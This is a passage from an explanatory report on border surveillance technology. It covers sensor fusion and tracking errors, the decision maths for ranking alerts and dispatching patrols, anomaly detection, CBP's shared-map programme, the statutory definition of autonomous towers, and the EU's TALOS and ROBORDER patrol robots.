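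Identity swaps are also hard to count. *Grouped Target Tracking and Seamless People Counting* (2025) tested radar tracking of one to three walking people against a depth camera with a range of about 6 metres. When people walked beyond that range, the camera's record of their identities could itself contain swaps.

### One person with two tracks

When two sensors detect the same person but the software fails to match the readings, the operating picture shows two people. A patrol that has found the person may then spend hours looking for a second one.

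Errors in tracking a person across several sensors usually arise because the sensors report different positions for that person. Each sensor measures positions relative to itself, and software converts them to map coordinates using the sensor's recorded location and direction. If a camera's recorded heading is off by half a degree, the person appears 13 metres out of place at a distance of 1.5 kilometres and 44 metres out of place at 5 kilometres.

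Judging distance with a single camera is much harder, because the software has to infer it from how far below the horizontal the person's feet appear. With a camera about 1.6 metres above the ground, Cheng and Cao found that tilting it by half a degree shifted positions by 2.7 metres one way and 4 metres the other. For a camera 10 metres up, flat ground 1.5 kilometres away lies less than 0.4 degrees below the horizontal. An error of half a degree could therefore place the person's feet above the horizon, where the software can't calculate a distance. This is a good reason to take the distance from a radar or laser rangefinder instead.

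Engineers call the alignment of sensors registration. Some systems do it continuously. *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024) describes one such system at sea, which aligns an infrared camera with a scanning radar while fusing their data.

The sensors' clocks also have to agree. If two clocks differ by two seconds, a car moving at 15 metres a second appears in two places 30 metres apart. Even with synchronised clocks, sensors report at different times, so a tracker has to project each track forward to the time of a reading before comparing the two. The uncrewed boat in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026), for example, has a radar that updates every 1.25 seconds and a lidar that updates ten times a second.

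An agency can reduce duplicate tracks by letting the software match readings that are further apart, but the software will then also merge people who are close together. The 3-metre limit that Cheng and Cao use for pairing radar and camera detections is reasonable in a car park. If two towers' readings of the same target differ by 40 metres, the limit has to be above 40 metres, and a group walking in single file can fit within that distance.

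### A test with one radar and one camera

Cheng and Cao measured the benefits and drawbacks of fusion. They mounted a small radar and a camera on a tripod and recorded people and cars moving freely around a 25-by-12-metre area in a parking lot. They also recorded a campus street and a busy intersection in light rain. The percentages below cover the first parking-lot scenario, which had one person and one car, and the intersection. Each is a share of all the objects present, added up over every frame.

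| Place and sensors | Missed | False objects | Identity swaps | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot, camera | 3.65% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.36 m |
| Parking lot, radar | 21.91% | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.57 m |
| Parking lot, both | 0.00% | 3.83% | 0.18% | 0.88 m |
| Intersection, camera | 6.20% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.52 m |
| Intersection, radar | 31.65% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.62 m |
| Intersection, both | 0.30% | 4.45% | 0.09% | 0.91 m |

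Fusion removed almost all the misses because the software keeps any object that either sensor detects. But it also produced false objects that neither sensor had produced alone. Cheng and Cao attribute them to disagreements between the positions the sensors reported, so many were probably duplicates of a real person or car. Counting misses, false objects and swaps together, the fused tracker did slightly worse than the camera alone in the parking lot (95.99% against 96.35% correct) and slightly better at the intersection (95.16% against 93.70%). An agency searching for injured people would accept more false objects to avoid misses, while one short of patrols might not.

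In the parking lot, the radar's misses were nearly all of the person. If the person and the car were present equally often, the radar missed the person about 43% of the time. A car's strong echo can hide a pedestrian's, and the radar had trouble separating objects close together. The score counts an identity swap only in the frame where it happens, even though the track may carry the wrong number from then on, so the small swap figures may understate how long targets were misidentified.

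Cheng and Cao took the reference positions from their own earlier fusion method, with manual corrections, so the position errors should be treated with some caution. The distances are also far shorter than those a border tower covers, so the table is better evidence of how fusion changes the mix of errors than of how often a tower would make them.

Fusion can also reduce false alarms if the software requires detections from two sensors before it raises an alert. Suppose two sensors each detect 95% of people, wrongly flag 2% of other objects and make their errors independently. If either one can raise an alert, the pair detects 99.75% of people and wrongly flags almost 4% of other objects. If an alert requires both, the pair detects about 90% of people and wrongly flags 0.04% of other objects. In *Fusion of Heterogenous Sensor Data in Border Surveillance*, Patino, Hubner and colleagues (2022)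 combined passive infrared motion detectors with thermal and daylight cameras to avoid the false detections that a single sensor such as radar often gives in dense vegetation.

### Handing a track from a tower to a drone

A tracker often has to keep following a target after the sensor that first detected it can no longer detect it. The uncrewed boat's radar covers distances from 50 to 1,612 metres, while its lidar is reliable only up to 50 metres. When another vessel comes within 30 metres, the tracker has to continue the radar track using lidar. The radar also has a 65-degree blind sector behind the boat. A tracker with no record of that sector would register the missing echoes as the vessel's departure and drop the track.

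Handing a track to a drone is harder because the drone has to travel. The tower's system sends an estimate of the person's position, speed and direction, with its uncertainty and the time it applies to. The drone flies there and points its camera, and software decides whether the person in the picture is the one the tower was tracking. In the plans Rahman describes, the drones could track and locate several targets at once, and send the locations and live video to agents in the field.

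If the tower keeps the person in view, it can send the drone updated positions throughout its flight. If the person walks behind a ridge just after the alert, the track soon goes out of date and the drone has to search. At 1.5 metres a second, the person could be anywhere within 450 metres after five minutes, the longest launch time the Border Patrol has in mind. That is an area of 64 hectares by the time the drone takes off. Meeting the agency's three-minute goal would cut that to 23 hectares.

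The drone adds its own errors. When it hovers at 100 metres with its camera angled down 45 degrees, a one-degree error in that angle shifts the person's estimated position by about 3.5 metres. If someone else is nearby, the drone may follow them instead and give them the original person's track number. Comparing paths is safer than comparing single positions. *MilliTRACE-IR* (2021), a contact-tracing system, links each person's radar track to their thermal-camera track by comparing the two over several successive moments. A tower and a drone could do the same if both had the person in view for a few seconds.

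### Sending raw data, detections or tracks

A system can fuse sensor output as raw data, detections or finished tracks. The choice affects how much data the network must carry and how much anyone can check afterwards. For example, the coastal radar in *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) divides each scan into 2,048 steps of distance and 720 of direction, or about 1.5 million cells. The sizes in the table assume one byte per cell, 50 bytes for each of 100 detections and 100 bytes for each of 10 tracks.

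| What each sensor sends | Size per scan | What an investigator could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 1.5 megabytes | Everything the sensor measured, if the agency stored it |
| Detections | 5 kilobytes | Which sensor reported what and when, but nothing below the detection threshold |
| Finished tracks | 1 kilobyte | Each sensor's conclusions, but not the readings behind them |

Raw data allow the most sensitive detection. An inflatable boat's echo may be too faint to pass the threshold in any one scan, but software can find the boat by adding up faint echoes that move steadily across several scans. Sending raw data needs a fast connection. Towers on satellite links do not send full-quality video, so a command centre cannot fuse it with other raw data in real time.

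Sending only tracks uses little bandwidth and makes it easier to connect equipment from different makers. But if one tower's tracker swapped two people before sending its tracks, the command centre would receive two plausible tracks and might not notice the error. Keeping a log of detections takes little extra storage and would let an investigator rerun the matching.

### Errors that sensors share

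Two cameras on one mast share an error if the mast has twisted in the wind, so their readings are not independent evidence. If each reading has a variance of 25, with 16 from the shared mast error and 9 from the camera itself, a Kalman filter that treats the errors as unrelated will calculate a fused variance of 12.5. The true variance is 20.5 (16 + 4.5), because averaging halves only the cameras' own part.

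The gap between the calculated and true error widens with more readings. After ten readings that share the same error from the mast, the filter calculates a variance of 2.5, a typical error of 1.6 metres. The true variance is 16.9, a typical error of 4.1 metres. As more readings arrive, the calculated typical error keeps shrinking towards zero, but the true one never falls below 4 metres.

Many trackers accept only detections that fit within a track's reported uncertainty. If that uncertainty is understated, the software may reject a correct reading from another tower and start a duplicate track.

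Counting one reading twice has a similar effect. Suppose a tower sends the command centre its track of the walker, with a variance of 3.3, and the centre sends it back as part of a combined picture. If the tower's software treats the returned track as new evidence, it will halve the variance to about 1.7, although no sensor has taken a new reading. This mistake is easy to make when fusing finished tracks, because a track does not normally list the readings behind it. Engineers can label every reading with its sensor and time so that the software uses it only once. They can also use a conservative rule called covariance intersection, which allows for an unknown overlap between the readings behind two tracks. For a position along a single line, it keeps the estimate with the smaller variance and does not reduce that variance further.

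Classification has the same problem. If two towers run the same neural network and both label a distant group as cattle, the second label adds little evidence, because the network may be making the same mistake twice.

### The Border Patrol's attempt at one shared map

CBP's plan for a common map of the Border Patrol's sensors began as the Common Operating Picture programme. A study completed in October 2019 compared five ways of acquiring the system. The federal investment summary reproduced in HigherGov's *CBP* describes software that would take in data from every accessible Border Patrol sensor, separate items of interest from simple detections and let operators control the sensors from one place. CBP expected the software to reduce operators' workload and the number of staff at command centres.

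GAO's previous annual assessment put the programme's estimated lifetime cost at $301 million. The programme received no procurement funding for fiscal year 2024, so its managers asked CBP to move $9.5 million from elsewhere in the agency. CBP refused, and the managers paused development. They had already finished some of the riskier work, including tests of sensors from the three companies contracted to build new towers. By October 2024 the programme had permission to operate at one site but was still waiting for the funds to begin.

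The programme manager also told GAO that the algorithms' "forecasting and correlation abilities" were at risk of not functioning. In tracking, forecasting usually means predicting where an object will be, and correlation means matching readings to objects. If the manager used the words that way, the first two steps of the tracking loop were at risk.

The programme, now called OPTIC (Operational Picture for Tactical Intelligence and Control), was still paused when GAO assessed it in 2026. Officials said it had received no money from the July 2025 budget law, and CBP had not begun testing it against any of its four main performance goals. GAO found that uncertainty over whether DHS would move OPTIC into the tower programme had helped delay approval of cost and schedule goals for the tower programme, which had lacked them since 2022.

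CBP has moved ahead with buying towers before connecting them. It planned to install the first 15 towers under its newer contracts without linking them to the shared picture. The number of suppliers may also grow, since CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, said in 2026 that four vendors had passed the agency's autonomy test. CBP still wants all the towers in one central system, according to FedScoop. That will require every vendor's equipment to use the same clock and map coordinates and to report its uncertainty in a comparable way. Where sensor feeds still appear on separate screens, operators have to do the data association themselves, judging whether a buried sensor's alarm and a figure on a tower's camera come from the same person.

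## Decision support for ranking alerts and sending patrols

Once a track appears on the operating picture, someone has to decide whether to send a patrol. Depending on what it displays, software can leave almost all of that decision to the operator or very little.

### Four kinds of output

If a tower detects one person at two in the morning while five other alerts are open, its software could produce any of these outputs.

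| Output | Example | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Description | One person at this point, walking north | What the sighting means, how urgent it is and what to do |
| Prediction | The person will reach the road in 20 minutes | Whether to believe the forecast and whether to act before then |
| Ranking | Handle this alert before the other five | Whether the order is right and whether any of the six needs a patrol |
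| Recommendation | Send the patrol at the road junction | Whether to accept, change or reject the plan |

An operator can check a description with a camera and a prediction by waiting 20 minutes to see if it comes true, but observation can't show that a ranking of alerts is right, because the right order depends on what the agency most wants to prevent. A recommendation about where to send a patrol depends on the same priorities and on facts the software may lack, such as whether the track between the patrol and a person on foot is flooded. MARISA (2020), an EU project on maritime surveillance, sorted its data services into three levels, which cover description and prediction but not priorities: observing what is there, understanding the situation and projecting what will happen next.

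A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, could put all four outputs into one fluent sentence, and the operator would have to work out which words came from a sensor. The uses CBP has described in public are more modest. CBP accounted for 83 of the 238 AI uses in DHS's 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop reports that one of CBP's software chiefs told a Google event that staff use Google's Vertex AI to search separate data sources. On HSDF The Podcast in December 2025, CBP's technology chiefs discussed a search tool that gives cited answers, and software agents that take over routine work from officers and analysts. These tools find and summarise records rather than handle alerts on the shared map.

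### When an alert justifies a patrol

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, meaning that someone is there. If the operator sends a patrol and nobody is there, the agency bears F, the cost of a wasted trip. If the operator sends no one and somebody is there, it bears M, the cost of a miss. (The sensor has done its job in this case, and the miss lies in the response.) Sending a patrol therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying put has an expected cost of p × M. Sending is cheaper when

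(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wasted trip, then F = 1, M = 20 and the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. An operator who accepts that ratio should send a patrol to an alert that is 95% likely to be false.

The example tower from the discussion of detection thresholds passes this test easily when 19% of its alerts are correct, but it fails on a quiet day, when only 2% are. Quiet days are probably common. According to Rahman, the Border Patrol made 98,708 apprehensions on the southwest border in fiscal year 2026. That is about 270 a day, or one a day for every seven miles of border. Some people cross without being caught, but a tower that covers three miles of border would still detect few people on an average day.

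The rule also assumes that a patrol always finds the person. If it succeeds with probability s, the condition becomes p × s > F / (F + M). Sending a patrol with an even chance of finding the walker is then justified only if the alert is at least 9.5% likely to be real. The rule thus favours alerts close to a road, where a patrol is more likely to find someone, over alerts in remote country, where an injured person has the least chance of other help.

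M, the cost of an unchecked crossing divided by the cost of a wasted trip, depends on what the agency counts as a loss. If a wasted trip costs $500 and an unchecked crossing costs $10,000, M is 20. If the agency also values preventing a death at $10 million, or 20,000 wasted trips, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the person will die without help raises M from 20 to 40.

| What the agency counts as lost if no patrol goes | M | Threshold |
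|---|---|---|
| An unchecked crossing | 20 | 4.8% |
| The crossing and a 1-in-1,000 risk of death | 40 | 2.4% |
| The crossing and a 1-in-100 risk of death | 220 | 0.5% |

The quiet tower's alerts, at 2%, justify a patrol only in the last row. The sensors, the software and the probability that someone is there are the same in all three rows. The rows differ in the danger to the person and in whether the agency counts it. An agency that leaves this danger out is still making a moral choice, because it values that person's life at zero.

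Patrols are also scarce, so the agency has to rank the alerts that pass. The expected gain from sending a patrol is p × M − (1 − p) × F. An alert that is 60% likely to be a walker near a town, with M = 20, has a gain of 11.6. A motionless shape in summer heat that is only 10% likely to be a person, with M = 220, has a gain of 21.1 and should come first. Software that ranks alerts by probability alone would put the walker first. If the detector's threshold discards everything below 30%, the operator will never see the motionless shape, and whoever set that threshold has already decided that no patrol will be sent to it.

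A cheaper response lowers the threshold. If a drone flight costs a twentieth of a patrol's trip and a confirmed sighting always brings a patrol, the threshold for launching the drone is 0.25% when M = 20. This is a good argument for the docked drones CBP is considering, although each extra flight may film someone who has done nothing wrong.

### How software flags unusual behaviour

Most boats at sea have every right to be there, so software looks for anomalies, meaning behaviour that departs from a rule or from past traffic. The European Union's framework for this work is Eurosur, established in 2013, through which member states and Frontex exchange information about the external borders. Its services include automatically tracking vessels, identifying anomalies and predicting a vessel's location, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang,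 Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024).

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) supplies vessel-behaviour alerts to Frontex and more than 20 countries. EMSA's *Automated Behaviour Monitoring* (2024) describes how software generates them from position reports, including those that ships broadcast by radio, and satellite detections of vessels. Users choose the type of behaviour, the area, who receives the alert and how it is sent. The types include drifting, meeting another vessel, suddenly changing speed and failing to report when expected. For border protection, EMSA suggests alerts for vessels that enter an area, head for shore or come within a set distance of it. The system has 50 algorithms and delivers alerts within about 15 minutes, during which a boat travelling at 20 knots could cover up to about 5 nautical miles.

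Software can also compare a ship's route with past traffic. It can divide the sea into squares, count the ships that have crossed each one and flag a ship in a square that ships seldom enter. Frontex uses maps from EMODnet, the EU's marine data network, to help detect abnormal vessel behaviour. EMODnet lists comparing a vessel's route with historical routes as one way to do this.

Neither method measures whether anyone has broken the law. A drifting boat may have engine trouble, two vessels that meet at sea may be exchanging crew, and a ship may leave its usual route to avoid a storm. But a smuggler who follows the ferry lane at the ferry's speed triggers no alert. An anomaly is evidence of a crime only to the extent that it is more common among smugglers than among everyone else. If half of smugglers and half of fishing boats head for a certain beach at night, an alert for that behaviour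 does not help distinguish between them.

Anomaly detection also works best on ships that report their positions, which migrants' boats rarely do. In its services to Frontex, EMSA looks for patterns of unlawful behaviour among reporting ships of 300 gross tonnes and above. For boats of 15 metres or less that do not report, satellite radar gives an early warning, and member states or Frontex follow up to identify the boat and possibly rescue the people aboard. The radar shows only that a small unidentified boat is at a certain point, so they have to find out whether it is smuggling, shipwrecked or fishing.

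On land, agencies also want software to judge people's behaviour. In a presentation to contractors, CBP asked for advanced AI to identify and track "suspicious activity" in cities, according to The Intercept's *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities* (2025). The presentation did not define the term, and CBP acknowledged on one slide that cities "make it difficult to separate normal activity from suspicious activity". Software can recognise a truck by its appearance, but a man who waits at a street corner for an hour may look the same whether he is a lookout or has missed his bus. Mohammad Tajsar, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, told The Intercept that no evidence supports the department's belief that suspicious behaviour predicts crime.

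The labels in a detector's training data can also introduce suspicion. The contractor GDIT told Defense One that its supplier's models learn to recognise "a person with a backpack that's full of potential contraband", using what border staff have seen over the past 10 to 20 years. A camera can't show what is inside the backpack. If the training examples came from people agents had stopped, the label reflects whom they stopped, and an operator who sees it on the screen may mistake a guess about the contents for something the camera observed.

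### Advising an operator how long to look

An operator with a queue of alerts also has to decide how long to spend on each. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) describes software that advises on this. In the paper's model, a drone collects images from several regions and adds them to a queue. The operator looks at the images in order and answers yes or no to whether something is wrong in the region. The software suggests how long to look at each image, combines the answers and decides where the drone goes next.

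The model treats looking as the slow accumulation of noisy evidence. After t units of time, the evidence has an average of μt in the right direction and a variance of σ²t, where μ measures how informative the images are and σ how noisy. For an operator with no prior opinion, the probability of a correct answer is

Φ(μ√t / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the values in the simulation by Srivastava and colleagues, μ = 0.3 and σ = 1, the operator is right 83% of the time after 10 units and 97% after 40. The last 30 units buy 14 percentage points while every other alert waits.

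The software weighs that gain against the delay. In a simplified version, a correct answer adds 1 to the score, and each unit of time subtracts 0.0015 for every task in the queue, including the one on the screen. The best time to spend on a task is then about 40 units if it is the only one and about 10 if there are eight. With eight tasks, the software advises the operator to decide sooner, at a 17% error rate instead of 3%, because the other seven lose value while they wait. If the penalty for delay is high enough, the best time is zero, which means skipping the task. In the simulation, the software dropped waiting tasks once it had found an anomaly, but at a border some of those tasks could be alerts about other people.

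A single answer is too unreliable to act on, so the software adds answers up with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total for each region, starting at zero. After a yes, it adds

log (probability of a yes if something is wrong / probability of a yes if nothing is)

After a no, it adds the same expression with "no" in place of "yes". This value is negative, so the total falls, but never below zero. It declares an anomaly when the total reaches a threshold, set at 5 in the simulation. For an operator who is right 83% of the time, each yes adds about 1.6, so reaching the threshold from zero takes four in a row. At 97% accuracy, it takes two.

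The floor at zero matters because a region can be empty for weeks before someone arrives. Without it, 100 correct "no" answers would take the total to about −158, and the software would need more than 100 "yes" answers to recover. These figures assume that the answers are independent. In practice, an operator who said yes last time expects to say yes again, so Srivastava and colleagues use a version of CUSUM that allows for dependent answers.

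The drone's next destination is random, with higher odds for suspicious regions. If one of four regions has a total of 4.7 and the others are at zero, the drone has a 40% chance of visiting that region next and a 20% chance of visiting each of the others. Srivastava and colleagues explain that an intruder who knows a fixed route can hide whenever the drone is due.

The extended model accounts for tiredness and forgetting, and suggests a rest when the operator has been busy for more than 85% of recent time. It leaves out boredom because the researchers found no empirical evidence to validate a model of it, yet boredom is CBP's explanation for missed detections and so the human weakness that matters most to the agency. The model also assumes that the operator follows the suggested times. Its results come from simulations with four regions, where an anomaly stays put until someone finds it.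 A camp or a stranded person would stay put, but someone walking could leave a tower's range before the fourth yes answer.

### Patrol planning as a game

People who want to avoid a patrol may change their route when the patrol changes its schedule. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, addresses this problem. Suppose one patrol has to guard two routes, one short and one long. An unguarded crossing is worth 4 to a crosser on the short route and 2 on the long one. A crosser who meets the patrol gets nothing. The patrol wants to minimize the crosser's gain.

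If the patrol always guards the first route, crossers take the second and gain 2. If it spends half its time on each, they take the first and gain an average of 2. Let x be the share of time on the first route. A crosser there gains 4 × (1 − x) on average, and a crosser on the second route gains 2 × x. The patrol does best when the two are equal, since otherwise crossers would pick the better one:

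4 × (1 − x) = 2 × x, so x = 2/3

The patrol should cover the first route two thirds of the time, which holds crossers to an average of 1.33 on either route. It has to choose at random each day, because crossers could learn a fixed pattern of two days on and one day off.

This answer assumes that crossers know how often the patrol guards each route and can work out the best response. A smuggler with a lookout on a hill may come close to this, but a family following a phone map does not. If 80% of crossers took the first route whatever the patrol did, guarding it permanently would hold crossers' average gain to 0.4. The two-thirds plan gives 1.33 however crossers behave, so it does worse when they are predictable but protects the patrol when they adapt. This protection fails if the agency has the routes' values wrong. If water along the second route makes it worth 3, crossers will take it and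 gain 2.

The US Coast Guard has used a game of this kind to schedule patrols in Boston harbour since 2011, with software called PROTECT. Its designers assumed that an attacker is more likely to choose better targets but does not always choose the best one. They compared the software's schedules with earlier ones written by people, and had a team of mock attackers assess the patrols. This evidence concerns trained people planning an attack on a port. It transfers poorly to migrants, who may know far less about the patrols and have different reasons for choosing a route.

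Defense One reports that multiple studies have found that border surveillance towers alone do not raise the rate of apprehensions. Crossers may be moving out of the towers' range, as the game predicts, but the result would be the same if patrols arrived too late. To separate these explanations, a study would have to measure crossings both near the towers and on the routes around them.

Forecasting instead assumes that past crossings are a guide to future ones. *Advancing the frontline* (Mills, 2026) describes a model that US Army data scientists are building for the military task force on the Mexican border, where commanders had been working from week-old data. The model runs on Maven, a military data platform, and uses regression, which fits a formula to past detections and other factors. Once it is ready, its forecasts are meant to generate recommendations on where to send mobile radars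 and reaction forces.

The model learns from detections, which depend on where the sensors are. A valley without radar produces few detections, so its forecast will be low, and commanders who follow the forecast will leave it without radar. Placing some radars at random would show whether valleys with low forecasts really have little activity. Mills sets an accuracy target of "three to five standard deviations", but a standard deviation measures spread, so the target does not specify how often the forecasts should be right. Mills also calls the criminal networks "highly adaptable", which is a reason to doubt that they will keep using last month's routes.

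### Planning for rescue as well as interception

In the patrol game, every encounter with a patrol counts as a loss for the crosser. A plan based on this assumption will send patrols to the wrong places, because a crosser with heatstroke benefits from being found.

The two-route example can include rescue. Suppose people get into serious trouble only on the long second route, and the agency counts a loss of D, on the same scale, when that route has no patrol. If D is 3, the original plan is still best, with a total loss of 3.33, made up of 1.33 from crossings and 2 from the two thirds of the time when nobody watches the second route. If D is 5, that plan's loss is 4.67, and it is better to move the patrol permanently to the second route. Crossers then use the first route freely, for a loss of 4, but nobody in distress goes without help. The best plan switches completely when D passes 4. As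 with the dispatch threshold, the patrol's location depends on how much the agency cares about people in danger.

In *Optimization for Secure and Humane Border Operations*, Farajzadeh and Trapp (2022) argue for planning security and rescue together. One security model in their review places sensors so that even the least exposed path across a border region exposes an intruder as much as possible. Rescue planners need to know where people get lost or run out of water, which may be somewhere else. Other models in the review divide the sea into zones for rescue boats according to where past incidents happened, or share the work evenly between boats and helicopters. Plans for rescue teams also have to allow for rest, different skills and jobs that take longer the later a team arrives.

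Farajzadeh and Trapp also want planners to count deprivation costs, the harm people suffer while they wait for something they need. A person without water suffers far more harm in the twentieth hour than in the second. M therefore rises with time, and an alert that did not justify a patrol at noon may justify one by evening even if no sensor has detected anything new. To account for this, software would have to keep the alert open after the track has ended and keep recalculating M from the temperature, the distance to water and the time since the last detection, instead of ranking alerts only when they arrive.

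## What towers and robots do without an operator

A person chooses where to send the patrol, even when software ranks the alerts. Other functions already run without continuous commands from an operator, and agencies call the machines that perform them autonomous. The word makes most sense when applied to a single function rather than to a whole machine.

### Autonomy, function by function

Scanning means searching an area for something of interest, and classifying means labelling what turns up. Following means keeping a sensor on a moving target. Moving means changing the machine's own position. Choosing a task means deciding which alert, place or target to attend to next. Using force means taking any physical action against a person or object, such as firing a rubber bullet or a laser beam.

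The table shows how these functions apply to a motion-activated camera, a tower like Anduril's that steers its own camera, and a self-launching drone of the kind CBP is considering.

| Function without an operator | Motion-activated camera | Self-steering tower | Self-launching drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | One fixed view | The whole area around it | Wherever it flies |
| Classifying | No | Yes | Yes |
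| Following | No | By turning its camera | By turning its camera and flying |
| Moving | No | No | Yes |
| Choosing a task | No | Which movement to look at | Which alert to fly to, under preset rules |
| Using force | No | No | No |

A single scale from "manual" to "fully autonomous" would hide these differences. A tower that classifies people but can't move might get the same score as a vehicle that drives itself while a person studies its video. The functions also differ in how easily someone can undo a mistake. The system may correct a wrong label when it processes the next camera image, but nobody can undo a gunshot, and a drone sent to the wrong place has already filmed whoever was there.

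### The definition in the 2025 statute

Section 90004 of the July 2025 budget law provides $6.168 billion for border technology, including surveillance equipment and inspection machines at crossing points. CBP may not spend this money on towers along the southwest or northern border unless it has tested them and accepted them as autonomous. The text, archived in AGORA as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), defines an autonomous system as one designed to use algorithms to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time" so that it can make "operational adjustments without the active engagement of personnel" or continuous human control.

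A motion-activated camera fails this test. EFF lists game cameras, which hunters use to photograph passing animals, among border surveillance tools. In a typical model, a heat sensor triggers a photograph when something warm moves in front of it. The camera detects the object without an operator but does not classify or track it. Software that labelled the photographs would add classification, but a camera with one fixed view would still lose a person after a few steps.

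The self-steering tower meets Congress's definition, as Congress presumably intended. Its radar and image software perform all four listed functions, and turning the camera is an operational adjustment. CBP has more than 350 of Anduril's standard towers, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. In December 2025, CBP ordered over 200 of the longer-range version for at most about $1.8 million each.

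The spending restriction does not cover drones, but a self-launching drone would meet the definition once its software tracked a target and turned the camera, regardless of whether it took off and flew over someone's house. A gun turret that tracked people by itself would also meet it, whether or not a person had to pull the trigger. The definition sets a minimum for perception and leaves out movement, the choice of task and force. That is reasonable in a rule for buying towers that need no one at a screen, but it makes the definition a poor guide to which machines need the closest supervision.

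Some of the statutory definition's terms are also vague. It sets no figure for "accurately", so it does not distinguish a tower whose alerts are right 19% of the time from one whose alerts are right 70% of the time. Any such distinction depends on how CBP tests the towers. The statute also lists "identify" and "classify" separately without explaining the difference. Under the Johnson criteria, identifying a figure requires more detail than classifying it as human, so a tower can do it only at much shorter range.

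The restriction on other towers applies only to this section's money, and it names the southwest and northern borders but not the maritime border. Many of the 1,497 new towers in GAO's assessment are probably not covered, because officials described them as coastal and maritime.

Critics objected that the clause favoured one company. In July 2025 a CBP spokesperson confirmed that Anduril was the only approved tower vendor, according to The Intercept's *Trump’s Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril*. GDIT announced on 22 April 2026 that CBP had certified its towers as well, according to Intelligence Community News' *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*, and CBP's commissioner has since said that four vendors have passed.

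### What TALOS and ROBORDER set out to do

Moving a robot is harder to automate than turning a camera, and the European Union has funded two large attempts at it. TALOS, short for Transportable Autonomous Patrol for Land Border Surveillance, ran from 2008 to 2012 and cost nearly €20 million, of which the EU paid €13 million. ROBORDER ran from 2017 to 2021 and cost €8.9 million, with €8 million from the EU.

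| Project | Stated aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TALOS | Ground vehicles and drones under one command centre | Two ground vehicles, with a simulated drone and sensor tower |
| TALOS | Vehicles that take measures to stop a crossing "almost autonomously" | Vehicles that only observed and detected |
| TALOS | Vehicles that find their own way | Driving between set points with satellite positioning, but no mature method without it |
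| ROBORDER | A "fully-functional autonomous border surveillance system" of air, sea, underwater and ground robots | Two successive prototypes, not ready for the market |
| ROBORDER | Early identification of illegal activity | Field demonstrations that the project called successful, with no public performance figures |

The TALOS aims come from the project's original description on CORDIS, and most of its results come from CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. ROBORDER set out its aims in its presentation *Autonomous Swarm of Heterogeneous Robots for Border Surveillance*.

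### How the TALOS vehicles worked

TALOS built two tracked vehicles on the same chassis. The Observer carried a Doppler radar and a camera that let an operator recognise a person or vehicle from more than a kilometre away. The Interceptor carried a microphone and loudspeaker so that the operator could question someone until a patrol arrived, while the Observer went on scanning. At one stage the consortium explored arming the Interceptor with non-lethal weapons, according to EUobserver's *EU-funded consortium unveils border-control robot*.

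A commander and an operator sat at two consoles in a transportable shelter. The operator could drive one vehicle at a time with a steering wheel, pedals and joysticks, or order it to a point on the map and let it drive there. For a self-driven trip, software first planned a route from a terrain map, accounting for slopes, soil and weather. As the vehicle moved, a laser scanner checked for obstacles, and a second planner steered around them and rejoined the route as soon as practical. In an emergency, the lower layers of the control software could override orders from above, including the operator's. If the operator ordered the vehicle to drive ahead and the scanner had detected a fallen tree in the way, the software would keep the vehicle from hitting it.

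The TALOS robots were autonomous mainly in their movement. Officers still defined the patrol routes, judged what the camera showed and decided whether to send a patrol. *The TALOS Project* (Tanas, Taberski and colleagues, 2012) explains "nearly autonomously" as "without constant human supervision", a more modest claim than the project's name suggests.

*Virtual prototyping in TALOS* (2013) reports that the consortium demonstrated both vehicles in Wrocław, Poland, in April 2012, near the end of the project. The final report concludes that one operator can supervise two vehicles. But during the demonstration phase, an escort vehicle stayed within a few hundred metres, ready to take control of a robot or stop it. This was a sensible precaution with a prototype, but it makes the demonstration weak evidence that the robots would save staff.

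Navigation was a more basic limit. With a correction signal from a reference station, the vehicles' satellite positioning was accurate to about a centimetre, but trees and hills can block satellite signals, and smugglers can jam them. The alternative is SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a vehicle uses its own sensors to build a map while working out its position on it. The final report calls the project's SLAM algorithms "still immature". It also says that the complete system may be too complex for some of Europe's border guards and suggests that companies use the system's parts separately.

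### What ROBORDER tried in the field

ROBORDER proposed more kinds of robot and more functions that would run without an operator. Its software was meant to turn an operator's intention into commands and choose which robots, sensors and radio links to use. AlgorithmWatch's *ROBORDER* quotes a project document that describes "a fully autonomous multi-robot systems" in which people contribute "only for inspection and supervision purposes". The operator would control the robots through a three-dimensional interface.

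The project tested its land and sea scenarios in Portugal, Bulgaria, Italy and Greece. In one scenario, ten people playing trespassers crossed on foot and split into two groups of five, which tests whether a tracker can split one track into two. Other scenarios used a van, a drone and a small boat approaching the shore. The team also staged an attack on the robots' satellite positioning and communications, a fair test because the system depends on both. Earlier plans had included sites on the Estonian-Russian border and in Hungary, Romania and Northern Ireland, none of which is on the list of test countries.

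Details of how well the robots performed are not public. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* states that the demonstrations "were implemented successfully", but gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or count of the times a person had to step in. AlgorithmWatch requested a report containing full details of the tests, but received it with the section on the tests blacked out. According to one business document, the finished framework would be "rather a prototype" than a product. The evidence therefore shows that the consortium put its robots into the field together, but not that they could run a patrol by themselves.

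Some of ROBORDER's work continues in REACTION, a Greek border surveillance project that also involves the research centre CERTH. CERTH did not answer when AlgorithmWatch and the German television programme ZDF Magazin Royale asked which ROBORDER components REACTION uses.

### Drones that launch on an alert

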